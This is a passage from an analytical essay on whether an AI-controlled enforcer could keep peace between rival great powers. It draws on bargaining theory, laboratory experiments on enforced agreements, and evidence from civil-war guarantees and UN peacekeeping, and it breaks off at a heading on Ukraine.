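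A baseline set for a future date could also start an arms race. Suppose the treaty permanently divides what is in dispute in proportion to the size of the two armies on the day the enforcer takes over. A state that builds an army 10% larger than its rival's gets about 52.4% of the disputed value each year instead of 50%. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, the increase is worth about 2.4 times the annual value of everything in dispute. A date in the past would remove this incentive, but the states would disagree about which date to use.

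Arms limits raise a similar problem. If R has 4 units of force and D has 1, cutting both forces by nine-tenths would preserve R's 0.8 chance of winning, but limiting each to 0.1 units would make the odds even. Neither army matters much while the enforcer works, so the states would mostly be arguing about how they would fare if it failed.

States would also disagree about what counts as a breach. A rule that bans only armed attack favours a state that can coerce others by cutting off trade, gas or river water. A state that depends on its neighbour's river would want the enforcer to treat a dam as an attack. A high standard of proof favours whichever state is better at hiding what it does. No treaty can list every case in advance, so someone would have to decide the ones it leaves out.

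This makes the power to amend the rules very valuable. If every party must consent to a change, the state that the original rules favour can block changes indefinitely. If a majority can change them, the states will compete for votes. Thomas Schelling met this problem in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), where he considered how an international army might police a disarmed world. He left open who would command the army, and even allowed for generals taking charge on alternate days, as they did in Rome's war with Hannibal. A machine could replace the generals, but the states would still have to decide who could change its orders.

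New technology would give the states another reason to disagree. If the treaty permits everything it doesn't mention, it favours the state that expects to invent new weapons first. If it prohibits new military technology until all parties approve it, a state that has fallen behind can use its veto to hold the leader back. Even a purely defensive system can upset the balance, which is why the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The states could let the machine classify new inventions, but then they would argue about the principles it should apply.

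If humans controlled a world army, there would be a constant struggle to capture it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that a jointly designed AI system could be tamper-proof and easy to verify, which would make capture less of a problem. But if nobody could change the system once it was installed, its original instructions would matter even more, and much of the struggle would take place while the states were designing it.

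### Ways to shorten the dispute

Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one state gives in at once because both expect it to. The states could toss a coin to decide which of them gives in. If the loser expected the winner to hold out, it would have no reason to ignore the result, because waiting would only leave it worse off. But Young found that people very rarely draw lots when the stakes are high.

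The states could also compromise. In the standard models, they agree immediately if they can choose any division and know each other's payoffs. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, there is no clear prediction, because as waiting becomes less harmful, the delay disappears in some equilibria and grows without limit in others. A state can show that it is tough by waiting, but the less waiting hurts, the longer it has to wait to prove anything. Measuring armies would not solve this, because the uncertainty is about how well each government can live without an agreement.

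States settle sooner when the alternative is worse. If each state lost 1 a year without a deal instead of 0.1, the average delay at a 1% discount rate would fall from 20 years to about 7. Fear of exclusion can also speed agreement. During talks on the European single market, France and Germany could credibly threaten to create a free trade area without Britain. Two great powers designing a machine to restrain each other can't use this threat, because neither gains much from an enforcer that leaves the other out.

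Another option is a sunset clause, which ends the agreement on a fixed date. If any deal the two states make will lapse ten years from now, outlasting the other state is worth at most about 1.9 instead of 20, and the average delay at a 1% discount rate falls to about 1.6 years. But if the same dispute recurred every decade, the states would spend about 16 years of each century without a deal, compared with a single delay of 20 years for a permanent agreement.

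The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought argues that the provision for a review may have made the treaty possible. Forethought also sees two problems with agreements that last for a fixed period. The stronger side will get a better deal at the next negotiation, and both sides may race to be the stronger one by then.

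A fixed term works especially badly when power is shifting. Suppose an enforcer guarantees D half the prize for ten years, while R's chance of winning a war rises to 0.8. Once the term ends, D can expect at most 0.36 a year. D could instead fight at the start and expect 0.4 a year, which it would prefer if it discounts the future by less than about 3.4% a year. A fixed term therefore makes the treaty easier to sign but brings back the commitment problem that the enforcer was supposed to solve.

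The states could instead begin with a small agreement and extend it, as *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay in favour of AI enforcement, predicts. But if they foresee a comprehensive and permanent settlement, the first agreement is no longer minor, because it might set the baseline or the voting rules for all the later ones. A patient state would then hold out over it almost as if it were permanent. A staged agreement lowers the stakes only if the states believe they can still change course between stages.

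### What each state needs to gain

A state will join only if it expects to do at least as well with the enforcer as without it. Economists call this a participation constraint. It matters most for the rising state, which has to give up advantages it would otherwise gain.

In the example of R and D, war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If R's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and both states are very patient, D will attack before the rise, and each state expects 0.4 a year from the war. Each will therefore accept any permanent share above 0.4, so an equal split would make both better off.

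Now suppose R's chance will rise only to 0.7. War will then be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to R, which leaves up to 0.44 for D. D would get only 0.4 by fighting now, so it prefers to wait, and there is no threat of war. R will refuse an enforcer that guarantees it less than 0.56, because it can get that much by waiting. But giving R 0.56 leaves D with 0.44, which is no more than D would have had without the enforcer. The two states would therefore have no reason to join unless joining also let them spend less on arms.

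| R's later chance of winning | What happens without an enforcer | Smallest share R will accept | Smallest share D will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Peace | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | Peace | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | D attacks now | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | D attacks now | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A state with better prospects may thus accept worse terms, because its rival would go to war to stop it from realising those prospects. The figures for peace are based on R later taking only what it could win by fighting. If D expected R to demand more, D might attack even when R's chance of winning would rise only to 0.7, and R would then have a reason to accept less than 0.56.

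R also has to believe the attack is coming. Suppose R's chance will rise to 0.8 if D leaves it alone, which would give R at least 0.64 a year. R will prefer an equal split only if it thinks an attack is more than about 58% likely. A government that doubts its rival's resolve will refuse to join, and its rival may then attack. D could try to convince R by mobilising its army, but this could start the war both are trying to avoid.

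The constraint also applies to leaders, whose interests may differ from their country's. In Powell's example, the ruling faction needs at least 0.656 for its country, so it would reject an equal split even if that split made most citizens better off.

Forethought considers a case in which neither side knows who is rising. The United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to a government. Each government would then value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so each would accept any division that gave it more than 1% of the total.

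The smallest share the leader would accept rises steeply as the outcome becomes clearer. A power with a 90% chance of winning would insist on about 40% of the resources, and one with a 99% chance would insist on about 91%. Forethought concludes that both sides should settle early, while they still have a lot to gain. It recognises that the leader may want to wait, but argues that the weaker side can offer the leader enough to settle at once.

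This conclusion depends on how governments value very large amounts of resources. If they valued every unit equally, no division would be better for both than the race, because Forethought's example includes no losses from fighting. In the early deal, both sides would also accept any share from 1% to 99%, so each has a strong reason to hold out for more. Fearon's model suggests that this bargaining could last until they are no longer uncertain.

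### Handing over the weapons

Even if both states accept the terms, they still have to transfer their weapons to the machine. Installing an enforcer could be one of the largest shifts in power in history, so Powell's condition for war applies to the installation. The enforcer can't prevent a war during the transfer because it isn't yet in charge.

Suppose R and D each have 1 unit of force and plan to give all of it to the machine in return for an equal split. As before, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces. The transfer puts weapons out of action for a time, so if D starts first, R can attack D with a full army. Once D has less than 0.6 units in service, an attack is worth more to R than the promised 0.5. The states can reduce this danger by transferring small amounts at the same time. The machine could also use the weapons it already controls to protect whichever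 state is attacked.

A more serious danger is that the machine secretly obeys one side. When each state has handed over a third of its weapons, the machine is as strong as either of them. When each has handed over half, the machine is as strong as both together, and they may be unable to take the weapons back. If D discovered before then that the machine would obey R, D would expect R's chance of winning to rise from 0.5 to 1, which is twice the rise that is enough to cause a war. A false report of this could have the same effect, and D would have little time to check it.

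D may refuse to join even if it isn't certain of a betrayal. If it expects 0.5 from an honest machine, nothing from a dishonest one and 0.4 from fighting now, it will join only if it thinks the chance of dishonesty is below 20%. If no war threatens and D can count on 0.44 by staying out, the limit falls to 12%. R has the same worry about D. Raising D's share to 0.55 would let D tolerate a 27% risk but lower R's limit to 11%, so better terms for one side make the other less willing to join.

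The states could instead keep their armies and build the enforcer a new one. Forethought proposes something similar, a jointly built, AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either power. In the earlier example, an enforcer needed 1.4 units to hold R to an equal split after R had grown to 4. If the states built that force while they had 1 unit each, and it turned out to obey R, R's chance of winning would rise to about 0.71, below the 0.75 at which D would prefer to fight immediately. Installing the enforcer this way is safer because D still has its army, but the states must pay for three forces instead of two.

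The states could wait to disarm until the machine had a record of impartiality. But a machine that secretly favoured R might behave impartially until D had disarmed, so that record would be only limited evidence that it was impartial. The states could also hand over their nuclear weapons last. In Powell's model, no shift in power causes war if war would destroy half the prize, so these weapons might keep the peace during the earlier transfers. The final transfer would then be the most dangerous, and until it took place the machine might be unable to punish a nuclear power.

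*Freeing Thucydides* argues that leaders will find the handover easier than it now seems, because AI systems will already run much of their armed forces and leaders will have learned to trust those systems. With AI already in place, a change of software might be enough to put an army under new command, which could make the transfer faster. But trusting a system that obeys their own orders gives leaders no particular reason to trust one that doesn't. A fast transfer would also leave less time to notice a mistake and reverse it.

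The handover can also threaten states outside the agreement. A third power that felt safe while R and D were busy deterring each other may now expect to face a machine that commands both their armies. It then has a reason to attack before the machine is ready, even if R and D are satisfied with the terms. To prevent this, R and D may have to offer the third power a place in the agreement, and it can then hold out for better terms.

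## Laboratory experiments with perfect enforcement

The political scientist Kai Quek tested an incorruptible machine enforcer on a very small scale in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Seventy Harvard students bargained over a prize of 10. War, the alternative to agreement, cost 2. The players began with equal power, 5–5, and the balance then shifted to 7–3. In some games, a player who had grown stronger could go back on the first offer and demand more. In the others, a computer held players to their first offer, so the weaker player could count on it after the shift.

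Players in Quek's experiment went to war in 59% of the games without enforcement and in 20% of those with it. Without enforcement, the stronger players reneged 93% of the time, so the fear of a broken promise was justified. Governments choose which guarantees to sign, so it is hard to tell from history whether a guarantee kept the peace or whether only peaceful states accepted it. Quek's players could not choose whether their agreements were enforced, so the experiment is better evidence than history that enforcement itself prevented wars.

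Fear of a broken promise cannot explain the wars that still happened when the computer enforced agreements, because the computer made breaking a promise impossible. In the early rounds, some players may have misunderstood the game or rejected offers they found insulting. Players seem to have avoided most of these wars as they gained experience. By the last rounds, the war rate had fallen to 6% with enforcement and risen to 65% without it. Governments would get much less practice, because a great power might face this decision only once in a generation.

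Quek also varied whether players had private information, and switched the treatments at round 6. In the two information conditions, players fought in 63% and 55% of games without enforcement, and in 17% and 23% of games with it. Private information had no clear effect on war. This is weak evidence against the information problem as a cause of war, because a sample of 70 people could easily miss a modest effect, and Quek tested only one form of private information, in a game where power was already shifting. A different prize or different odds could make a risky low offer much more tempting.

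### When a longer future leads to more war

If a weaker player fights because of what a stronger opponent will do later, people should fight more when the future matters more. This prediction is surprising because in most cooperation experiments, people treat each other better when they expect to meet again. Tingley tested it by varying the chance that a game would continue.

Two players, A and B, divide a prize of 1 in each period. A makes an offer, and B accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each player 0.2, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and all later ones. A has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70% chance from then on. After each period, the game continues with a probability of 30% for half the participants and 70% for the rest.

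When the game is likely to be short, B expects 0.8 in total from fighting immediately, and a first offer of about 0.73 is enough to prevent a fight. When the game is likely to be long, B expects about 2.13 from fighting. Even if A offers the entire prize in the first period, B expects only 1.56 from accepting, because A will offer 0.24 in each later period. B should therefore fight no matter what A offers.

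Tingley had 36 participants in each version, who played a series of opponents and then repeated the whole exercise. The second time, players in B's position rejected 51% of first-period offers in the short game and 63% in the long one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The rejection rates were almost identical the first time, and the difference was not significant when Tingley combined both sets of games.

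The evidence is stronger for generous offers. When A offered at least 0.7, players in the repetition rejected 35% of offers in the short game and 61% in the long one. This comparison matters most for the theory, because B should accept most such offers in the short game and none in the long one. Many of the other fights in the short game happened because A offered too little, which an enforcer of promises would not prevent. Even in the repetition, A's average offer in that game was only 0.63, too low to make peace worthwhile for B.

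In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) found a larger effect in a game where neither player was in decline. They had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play for a prize of 100 points a round. If both players settled, they split the prize, and each kept 20 points after a required payment of 30 for arms. If either fought, both paid for arms one last time, the fight destroyed 30 points, and a random draw picked the winner. The winner then collected the full 100 points in any later round without arming, and the loser got nothing.

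| Chance of another round | Expected total from settling | Expected total from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs who settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Either player could start a fight, so settlements were rarer than the individual choices might suggest. Every session shows a clear difference between a single round and a longer game. The difference between a 50% and a 75% chance of continuing is less consistent, because participants who saw the chance rise during the session fought more often at 75%, but those who saw it fall did not.

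The software in this game already enforced one kind of agreement perfectly. Once two players agreed to split the prize, it repeated the split in every later round, and neither could revoke it. Players still fought, because the settlement did not cover arms and winning a war was the only way to stop paying for them. This resembles the costly peace that Coe described.

McBride and Skaperdas did not test enforced disarmament, but its value can be estimated from their payoffs. Without arms, each player would get 50 points a round. With a 50% chance of another round, that comes to an expected 100 points, compared with 55 from fighting. An enforcer could charge each player up to 22.5 points a round before fighting became more attractive. With a 75% chance, the limit falls to 11.25 points. More patient players would accept only a smaller charge because they would expect to pay it for more rounds,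 whereas they would bear the loss from war only once.

The game makes war look unusually attractive by having a fight damage only one round's prize. If the fight also destroyed 30% of the prize in every later round, fighting would be worth 40 points at a 50% chance of continuing, the same as settling. At a 75% chance, fighting would be worth 110 points, still more than the 80 from settling. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on an earlier version of this experiment, adds that cooperation is more likely when the damage from war grows with the amount of arms. Disarmament would then have the drawback of making war less destructive.

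### Keeping a bargain without an enforcer

Without enforcement, 41% of Quek's games still ended peacefully, so any estimate of an enforcer's effect has to allow for agreements that people would have kept anyway. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues measured how often people keep agreements without enforcement when the prize is indivisible, the case for which Powell proposed a lottery.

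The 198 participants played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair could settle who got a prize of 100 by tossing a coin, but the result was not binding. If either player rejected it, both spent money on a contest in which spending more gave a better chance of winning. Players who cared only about money would each spend 25 on the contest and expect a net gain of 25. The loser of the toss should therefore always reject the result.

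When the experimenters tossed the coin for everyone, the losers accepted the result 58% of the time, and pairs avoided a contest in 54% of rounds. A binding toss would have prevented the contests in the other 46%. Both figures depend on repetition, because someone who loses one toss has an even chance of winning the next, provided the pair keeps using the coin. The experiment is therefore a better model of states that take turns using a fishing ground than of a state that has to give up a city permanently.

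The experimenters also let some pairs decide whether to toss the coin. Both players agreed to the toss in 71% of rounds when it was free, but in only 26% when it cost each of them 5.

| How pairs came to use the coin | Rounds with a toss | Tosses that both players accepted | Rounds without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed on everyone | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Chosen, free | 71% | 58% | 41% |
| Chosen, at a cost of 5 each | 26% | 76% | 20% |

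The fee made agreements the most reliable but also led to the least peace. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying it signalled a willingness to cooperate, and that having to pay discouraged those who would have rejected the result. An arms treaty with intrusive inspections might similarly have an excellent compliance record mainly because the states most likely to cheat had stayed out. In the experiment, though, five pairs that never used the costly coin in the rounds analysed spent so little on their contests that they earned more than they could have by using it every time.

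Unenforced offers can also make conflict worse. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, an experiment by two members of the same team, one player could offer the other a payment for peace, but the recipient could accept it and still fight. Larger offers made conflict less likely. But players whose offers failed to secure peace responded spitefully by spending more on fighting.

### Choosing to be bound

Quek's players had no say in whether the computer enforced their offers. States would have to agree to an enforcer, and some might prefer to stay out while others accepted its restraints. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied this choice in groups of four.

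Each player in their experiment received 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common fund. In one version, every point in the fund paid 0.4 points to each of the four players, so contributing a point cost the contributor 0.6 points but gave the group 1.6. Before deciding, players could volunteer for an institution that forced its members to contribute everything. It cost its members 2 points in total and took effect only if every volunteer then voted for it. Players who had not volunteered could contribute nothing and still share in the fund.

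If nobody contributes, everyone has 20 points. If all four join the institution, each gets 31.5. If three join and the fourth contributes nothing, the members get about 23.3 each and the outsider gets 44. The members still earn more than they would without the institution, so people who cared only about their own earnings in that round would accept this outcome, though each of the four would rather be the outsider.

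Groups formed an institution in 43% of rounds in this version. In another version, where each point in the fund paid 0.65 to every player, they formed one in 61% of rounds in which somebody volunteered. Institutions became more common as players gained experience, and the whole increase came from institutions that included all four players. These four-player institutions made up 83% of the institutions in the 0.4 version and 68% in the 0.65 version. When only some players volunteered, they usually voted the institution down, even when it would have made them better off.

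Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these refusals to a dislike of unfairness. They could also have been tactical. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so three volunteers could give up a small gain in one round to persuade the fourth to join in the next. Either explanation suggests that one large state could block an enforcer by refusing to join, even if the others would benefit from creating one without it. The comparison with arms control is imperfect because an outsider in this game is completely safe, while a state that did not join a powerful military enforcer would have reason to fear it.

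People may also change their minds about enforcement after seeing it work. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) put participants in groups of 12 and let them choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community with sanctions and one without. Members of the community with sanctions could pay one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Most participants avoided sanctions at first, but almost all eventually moved to the community that had them.

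The original experiment had only 84 participants, all at one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. They set three tests in advance: by the last round, a large majority would choose the community with sanctions, and its members would contribute more and earn more than members of the community without them. The results passed all three tests in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich.

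The results in Oxford and Warsaw were weaker. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, compared with 97% in Zurich. In both cities with weaker results, members of the community with sanctions earned slightly more, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In all seven places, members of the community with sanctions contributed far more than those without. Lo Iacono and colleagues had also planned to run the experiment in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic prevented this, so it is unclear whether the finding holds outside Europe.

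These participants had two advantages that states considering a machine enforcer would lack. They could watch other people live under sanctions before trying it themselves, and they could leave after any round. Two rival great powers have no other state of comparable strength to watch, and an enforcer that either could leave at will would not reassure the declining power. Participants in this experiment also punished each other and had to pay to do so, so the results concern the appeal of sanctions more than that of a neutral third party.

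### An enforcer that might fail

In the experiments by Quek and by Kosfeld and colleagues, the software made it impossible to break a promise. A real enforcer can only make breaking a promise unprofitable, and the parties have to believe that it will. Tingley's long game can be used to calculate how much doubt would bring back war. Suppose A promises B 0.7 in every period and an enforcer guarantees it. B expects a total of 2.33 if the guarantee holds, compared with 2.13 from fighting at the start. If the guarantee fails as soon as A has grown stronger, B expects only 1.26. B should therefore accept the promise only if it puts the chance of failure below about 19%.

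Quek's players never had to make this judgement. They might have fought much more often if they had been told that the computer would ignore one broken promise in four, or that it might secretly favour their opponent. An experiment could test both possibilities cheaply. Research on trade has a similar gap. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, an experiment on contracts with 246 students, lists costly or imperfect enforcement as a subject for future work.

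The experimenters also chose the rules. Kosfeld's players could accept or reject an institution that treated all its members alike, but they could not propose one that required less of them than of others. To test Fearon's theory of delay, an experiment would have to let players choose between rival sets of rules and charge them for every round without agreement.

Players in these games could not attack the enforcer, hide an army from it or bribe the programmer, and the enforcer did not need their weapons to enforce its decisions. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the period in which states hand over their forces.

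Each participant also decided alone, for modest sums. Tingley's participants earned an average of $17 in the short game and $24 in the long one. A government has factions and risks far more than a student does, though the higher stakes could affect the results in either direction. Leaders might be more reluctant to fight because people would die, or to rely on an enforcer because they could not recover from a betrayal. Tingley sees no clear reason why officials would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That is a fair argument about the direction of the effect, but it gives little indication of its size. Even among students at European universities, the share who chose sanctions varied by more than 30 percentage points between laboratories.

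## The record of human guarantors and preventive wars

No government has ever had an enforcer as reliable as the computer in Quek's experiment, but outside powers have often promised to protect both sides of a peace settlement. Most of the evidence on these promises comes from civil wars. Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reports that negotiation ended only 20% of civil wars from 1940 to 1990, compared with 55% of wars between states.

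Her explanation is a commitment problem. States that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so a state whose rival cheats is often no worse off than before. But the two sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their forces, and a side that has disarmed may not survive a betrayal. Two states handing their weapons to a machine would be in much the same position.

### Guarantees in civil wars

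Walter examined 41 civil wars. In 17 of them the two sides held serious talks, and almost all of these talks produced at least a ceasefire agreement. Only eight wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years. In six of those eight, an outside power had promised to protect the parties while they carried out the settlement, and no settlement with such a promise failed.

Among the wars that reached serious talks, settlements succeeded in all 6 cases with a guarantee and in 2 of the 11 without one. Including the 24 wars that never reached serious talks lowers the second figure to 2 of 35, which overstates the contrast. The two settlements reached without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's theory because the warring parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

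Rival explanations fit the cases less well. Only one of the seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, and wars over easily divided territory were no more likely to settle than others. This is some evidence that indivisible stakes were not the main obstacle to settlement. Costly wars settled somewhat more often, including three of the five that had reached a military stalemate.

Outsiders choose which settlements to guarantee, and they may prefer those that would have held anyway. Walter couldn't correct for this statistically because her regression included no failed guarantees. She relied instead on what the negotiators said and did. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, refused to start disarming until a UN force of 12,000 was in place. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), called the British and Commonwealth troops at his soldiers' assembly points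 "really vital", because they kept the Rhodesian army from attacking. Leaders might exaggerate such fears to get better terms, but these statements are better evidence of cause than the raw count.

The perfect record is also partly due to Walter's definitions. She counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, which partly builds success into the measure. This affects the two Lebanese cases. Historians also usually date the end of the second Lebanese war to 1990, not 1976. Without these cases the comparison is 4 out of 4 against 2 out of 11. In Laos and Vietnam, foreign troops left after the ceasefires of 1973 and fighting soon resumed. Walter counts neither as a guarantee, since the outside power never meant to stay. But a government deciding whether to disarm has to guess which guarantors will stay, and her figures cover only those that did.

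In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter added a second requirement. Groups carry out a settlement when outsiders protect them during demobilisation and the treaty also guarantees them a share of power in the first postwar government. Her earlier cases suggest that outside protection and power-sharing can partly replace each other. Fourteen thousand American troops backed Lebanon's 1958 agreement, which provided for little more than a coalition cabinet. Sudan's 1972 agreement was backed only by the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise, but it gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. An enforcer would therefore need less force where the treaty left each side some means of protecting itself.

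### What peacekeepers add

Peacekeepers are soldiers, police or observers whom the United Nations or another body sends to help maintain a ceasefire. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Virginia Page Fortna (2004) studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars. War resumed in 42% of those without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is fragile. Peace usually lasts longer after one side has won outright, and the UN rarely sends peacekeepers after such victories. Among post-Cold War cases with no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 without a UN mission and 8 of the 23 with one. Fortna also found that peacekeepers deployed with the parties' consent were less likely to go where the parties had signed a formal peace treaty.

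She then adjusted for how each war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed, the country's wealth and several other factors. After 1989, the risk that war would resume was 68% lower while peacekeepers were present. If the risk without them were 10% a year, the chance of another war within five years would fall from 41% to 15%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 50 cases. Fortna's standard error implies a true reduction anywhere from about 4% to 89%. For the whole period from 1947 to 1999, the estimated reduction was 32%, which could easily be due to chance.

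These adjustments cover only what Fortna could measure. Parties that accept peacekeepers may already be more willing to keep the peace, which would make the missions look more effective than they are. Two other features of the study make them look less effective. Her data probably omit many short ceasefires that collapsed with no peacekeepers present, and the 68% figure leaves out any effect that lasts after a mission ends. When Fortna included that lasting effect, the estimated reduction rose to 84%. Her separate work on ceasefires between states also found that peace lasts longer with peacekeepers.

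Later research has mostly agreed. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, review numerous studies and conclude that researchers should move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking how, when and why it does. In an article on their review, Sam Ratner reports that violence against civilians consistently drops when peacekeepers arrive, and that some studies closely link the drop to the number of peacekeepers.

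Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the conflict-reducing effect of UN peacekeeping operations*, simulated what UN peacekeeping could have achieved between 2001 and 2013. They estimate that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping, and prevented 150,000 deaths, at about $1.3 million per life saved. The simulation takes its effects from a statistical model of past missions, so any error in that model also affects the simulation, and the results aren't independent evidence that peacekeeping works.

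Stopping the fighting may also make a final settlement less urgent. Greig and Diehl argue in *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* that the belief that peacekeeping generally helps peacemaking is largely wishful thinking. Fortna's results do not address this claim, because she counts any absence of war as peace. If Greig and Diehl are right, an enforcer could preserve a truce for decades without resolving the dispute, and it would have to stay until the dispute ended.

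The UN can lose the means to keep a promise even when peacekeeping works, and support for its missions has weakened. *What Future for Peace Operations* (2025) describes strong academic agreement that peacekeeping reduces violence, but also growing disenchantment with what missions can deliver. The number of active UN peacekeeping missions fell from sixteen to eleven between 2015 and 2024.

None of this evidence concerns a great power restrained within its own borders. Peacekeepers rarely go to countries with large armies. India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines resisted peacekeepers in their own civil wars, although they sent troops to missions elsewhere. Nobody has sent peacekeepers to China or Russia. In Fortna's data, the only mission in a country with a larger-than-average army was the intervention in Iraq after 1991.

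### Watching compared with punishing

Walter argued that a guarantor needs enough force to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. If punishment were the main reason peacekeeping missions succeed, the most heavily armed should do best, but Fortna found the opposite. Observer missions are small and unarmed, traditional missions carry light weapons, and multidimensional missions add civilians who run elections or train police. Enforcement missions have more troops and heavier weapons, and do not always need the parties' consent.

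The table gives her estimates for the years after 1989. A value of 1 means the risk of renewed war is the same as without peacekeepers. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from her standard errors.

| Type of mission | Estimated risk of renewed war | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.19 | 0.02 to 1.8 |
| Traditional | 0.14 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Multidimensional | 0.47 | 0.12 to 1.9 |
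| Enforcement | 0.57 | 0.08 to 4.1 |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. Enforcement missions also went to harder wars, all of which had at least three factions. The figures therefore do not prove that weapons make peacekeepers less effective, but they make it hard to believe that missions work only by threatening to defeat whoever cheats.

In Walter's own cases, too, guarantors sent forces that could not have won a war against the parties. Britain and other Commonwealth countries sent only 1,200 troops to Zimbabwe, and in Nicaragua 260 unarmed UN observers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers oversaw the rebels' disarmament. The Zimbabwe treaty also placed many of the assembly points near the border so that the rebels could escape if the government attacked, and white settlers kept their right to British citizenship.

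In a 2011 interview with Rousbeh Legatis, published as *Q&A*, Fortna said that peacekeeping works in four ways. It makes war less attractive and peace more rewarding, eases each side's fear of the other's intentions, keeps accidents from escalating, and discourages either side from shutting the other out of politics. Only the first involves punishment, and it also includes rewards such as aid. Patrols can also change how ordinary people behave. WashU's *Keeping the peace* describes research by William Nomikos, who found that patrols make people more optimistic about the risks of dealing with members of other groups.

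No study has measured how much each of these contributes. Missions combine them, and a mission that brings more troops usually also brings more money, observers and diplomatic attention. The success of unarmed observers suggests that information and reassurance can be enough when both sides want peace and each fears that the other does not. This makes a machine that only monitors look promising in such cases, since it could watch more places than 260 observers and would not have to leave. It looks less promising against a rising state that would gain by breaking its word, because revealing the breach to its rival would not reduce that gain.

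A small force can also deter attacks as a trip wire. An army that kills even a few British soldiers risks war with Britain. Destroying an unmanned sensor is less risky, because nobody dies and no voters demand revenge. A machine that replaced peacekeepers would therefore have to use force itself or persuade the parties that governments would respond to lost equipment as they do to lost soldiers.

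### Why guarantees fail

Fortna lists nine cases after the Cold War in which war resumed despite a UN mission, including two in Angola and two in Rwanda. Rwanda is the clearest example of a guarantor that lacked the will to act. About 2,500 UN troops were there to oversee a peace agreement between the government and Tutsi-led rebels. In January 1994 their commander reported that an informant had told him of hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsis, but UN headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. When the genocide began in April, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to reduce the force to 270.

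A machine with the orders and means to act on such a warning would have had no reason to withdraw after losing ten robots. But its makers would have had to decide in advance how much evidence justified a raid, and the Security Council would have had to leave it alone once it began to fight. The governments that abandoned the UN force could just as easily have switched off a machine they controlled.

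Walter counts Sudan's 1972 peace agreement as a success because it lasted more than five years. Soldiers overthrew its guarantor, Emperor Haile Selassie, in 1974. The peace lasted another nine years, which suggests that the treaty's internal arrangements mattered more than his promise. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the southern regional government, and the war resumed. A machine could have outlasted the emperor, but to keep the peace it would have needed the power to overrule a president inside his own country.

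Peacekeeping between states can fail because it depends on the host's consent. After the Suez crisis of 1956, the UN stationed peacekeepers on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel. They stayed until Egypt told them to leave in May 1967. The UN complied, and Israel attacked Egypt less than three weeks later. Duursma, Bara and Wilén discuss consent as a principle of UN peacekeeping, along with impartiality and limited use of force. A guarantor that leaves whenever one party asks offers little protection against that party, but many governments would not admit one that could refuse to leave.

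An impartial guarantor may also lack the will to enforce an agreement. Walter thinks a guarantor's promise is credible only if the guarantor has a stake in keeping it, such as an alliance, an investment or an old colonial tie. Syria's interest in Lebanon made its military presence there convincing, but that interest also kept Syrian troops in the country until 2005. A machine might avoid this conflict because it could act on its rules rather than self-interest. The parties would then have to trust those rules, although they have had much more practice judging a guarantor's motives.

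Finally, a guarantee can fail because the parties don't believe in it. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes with Anjali Dayal* (2021), Dayal says that fourteen or sixteen large studies have found peacekeeping effective, but most people don't think of it that way. She argues that a guarantee can reassure people only if they know it works. The dramatic failures are better known than the successes. A machine would start with no record, and its first public mistake might shape its reputation more than years of quiet success. Walter adds that people may reject a plan that is 95% safe if its failure could kill them.

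### Ukraine

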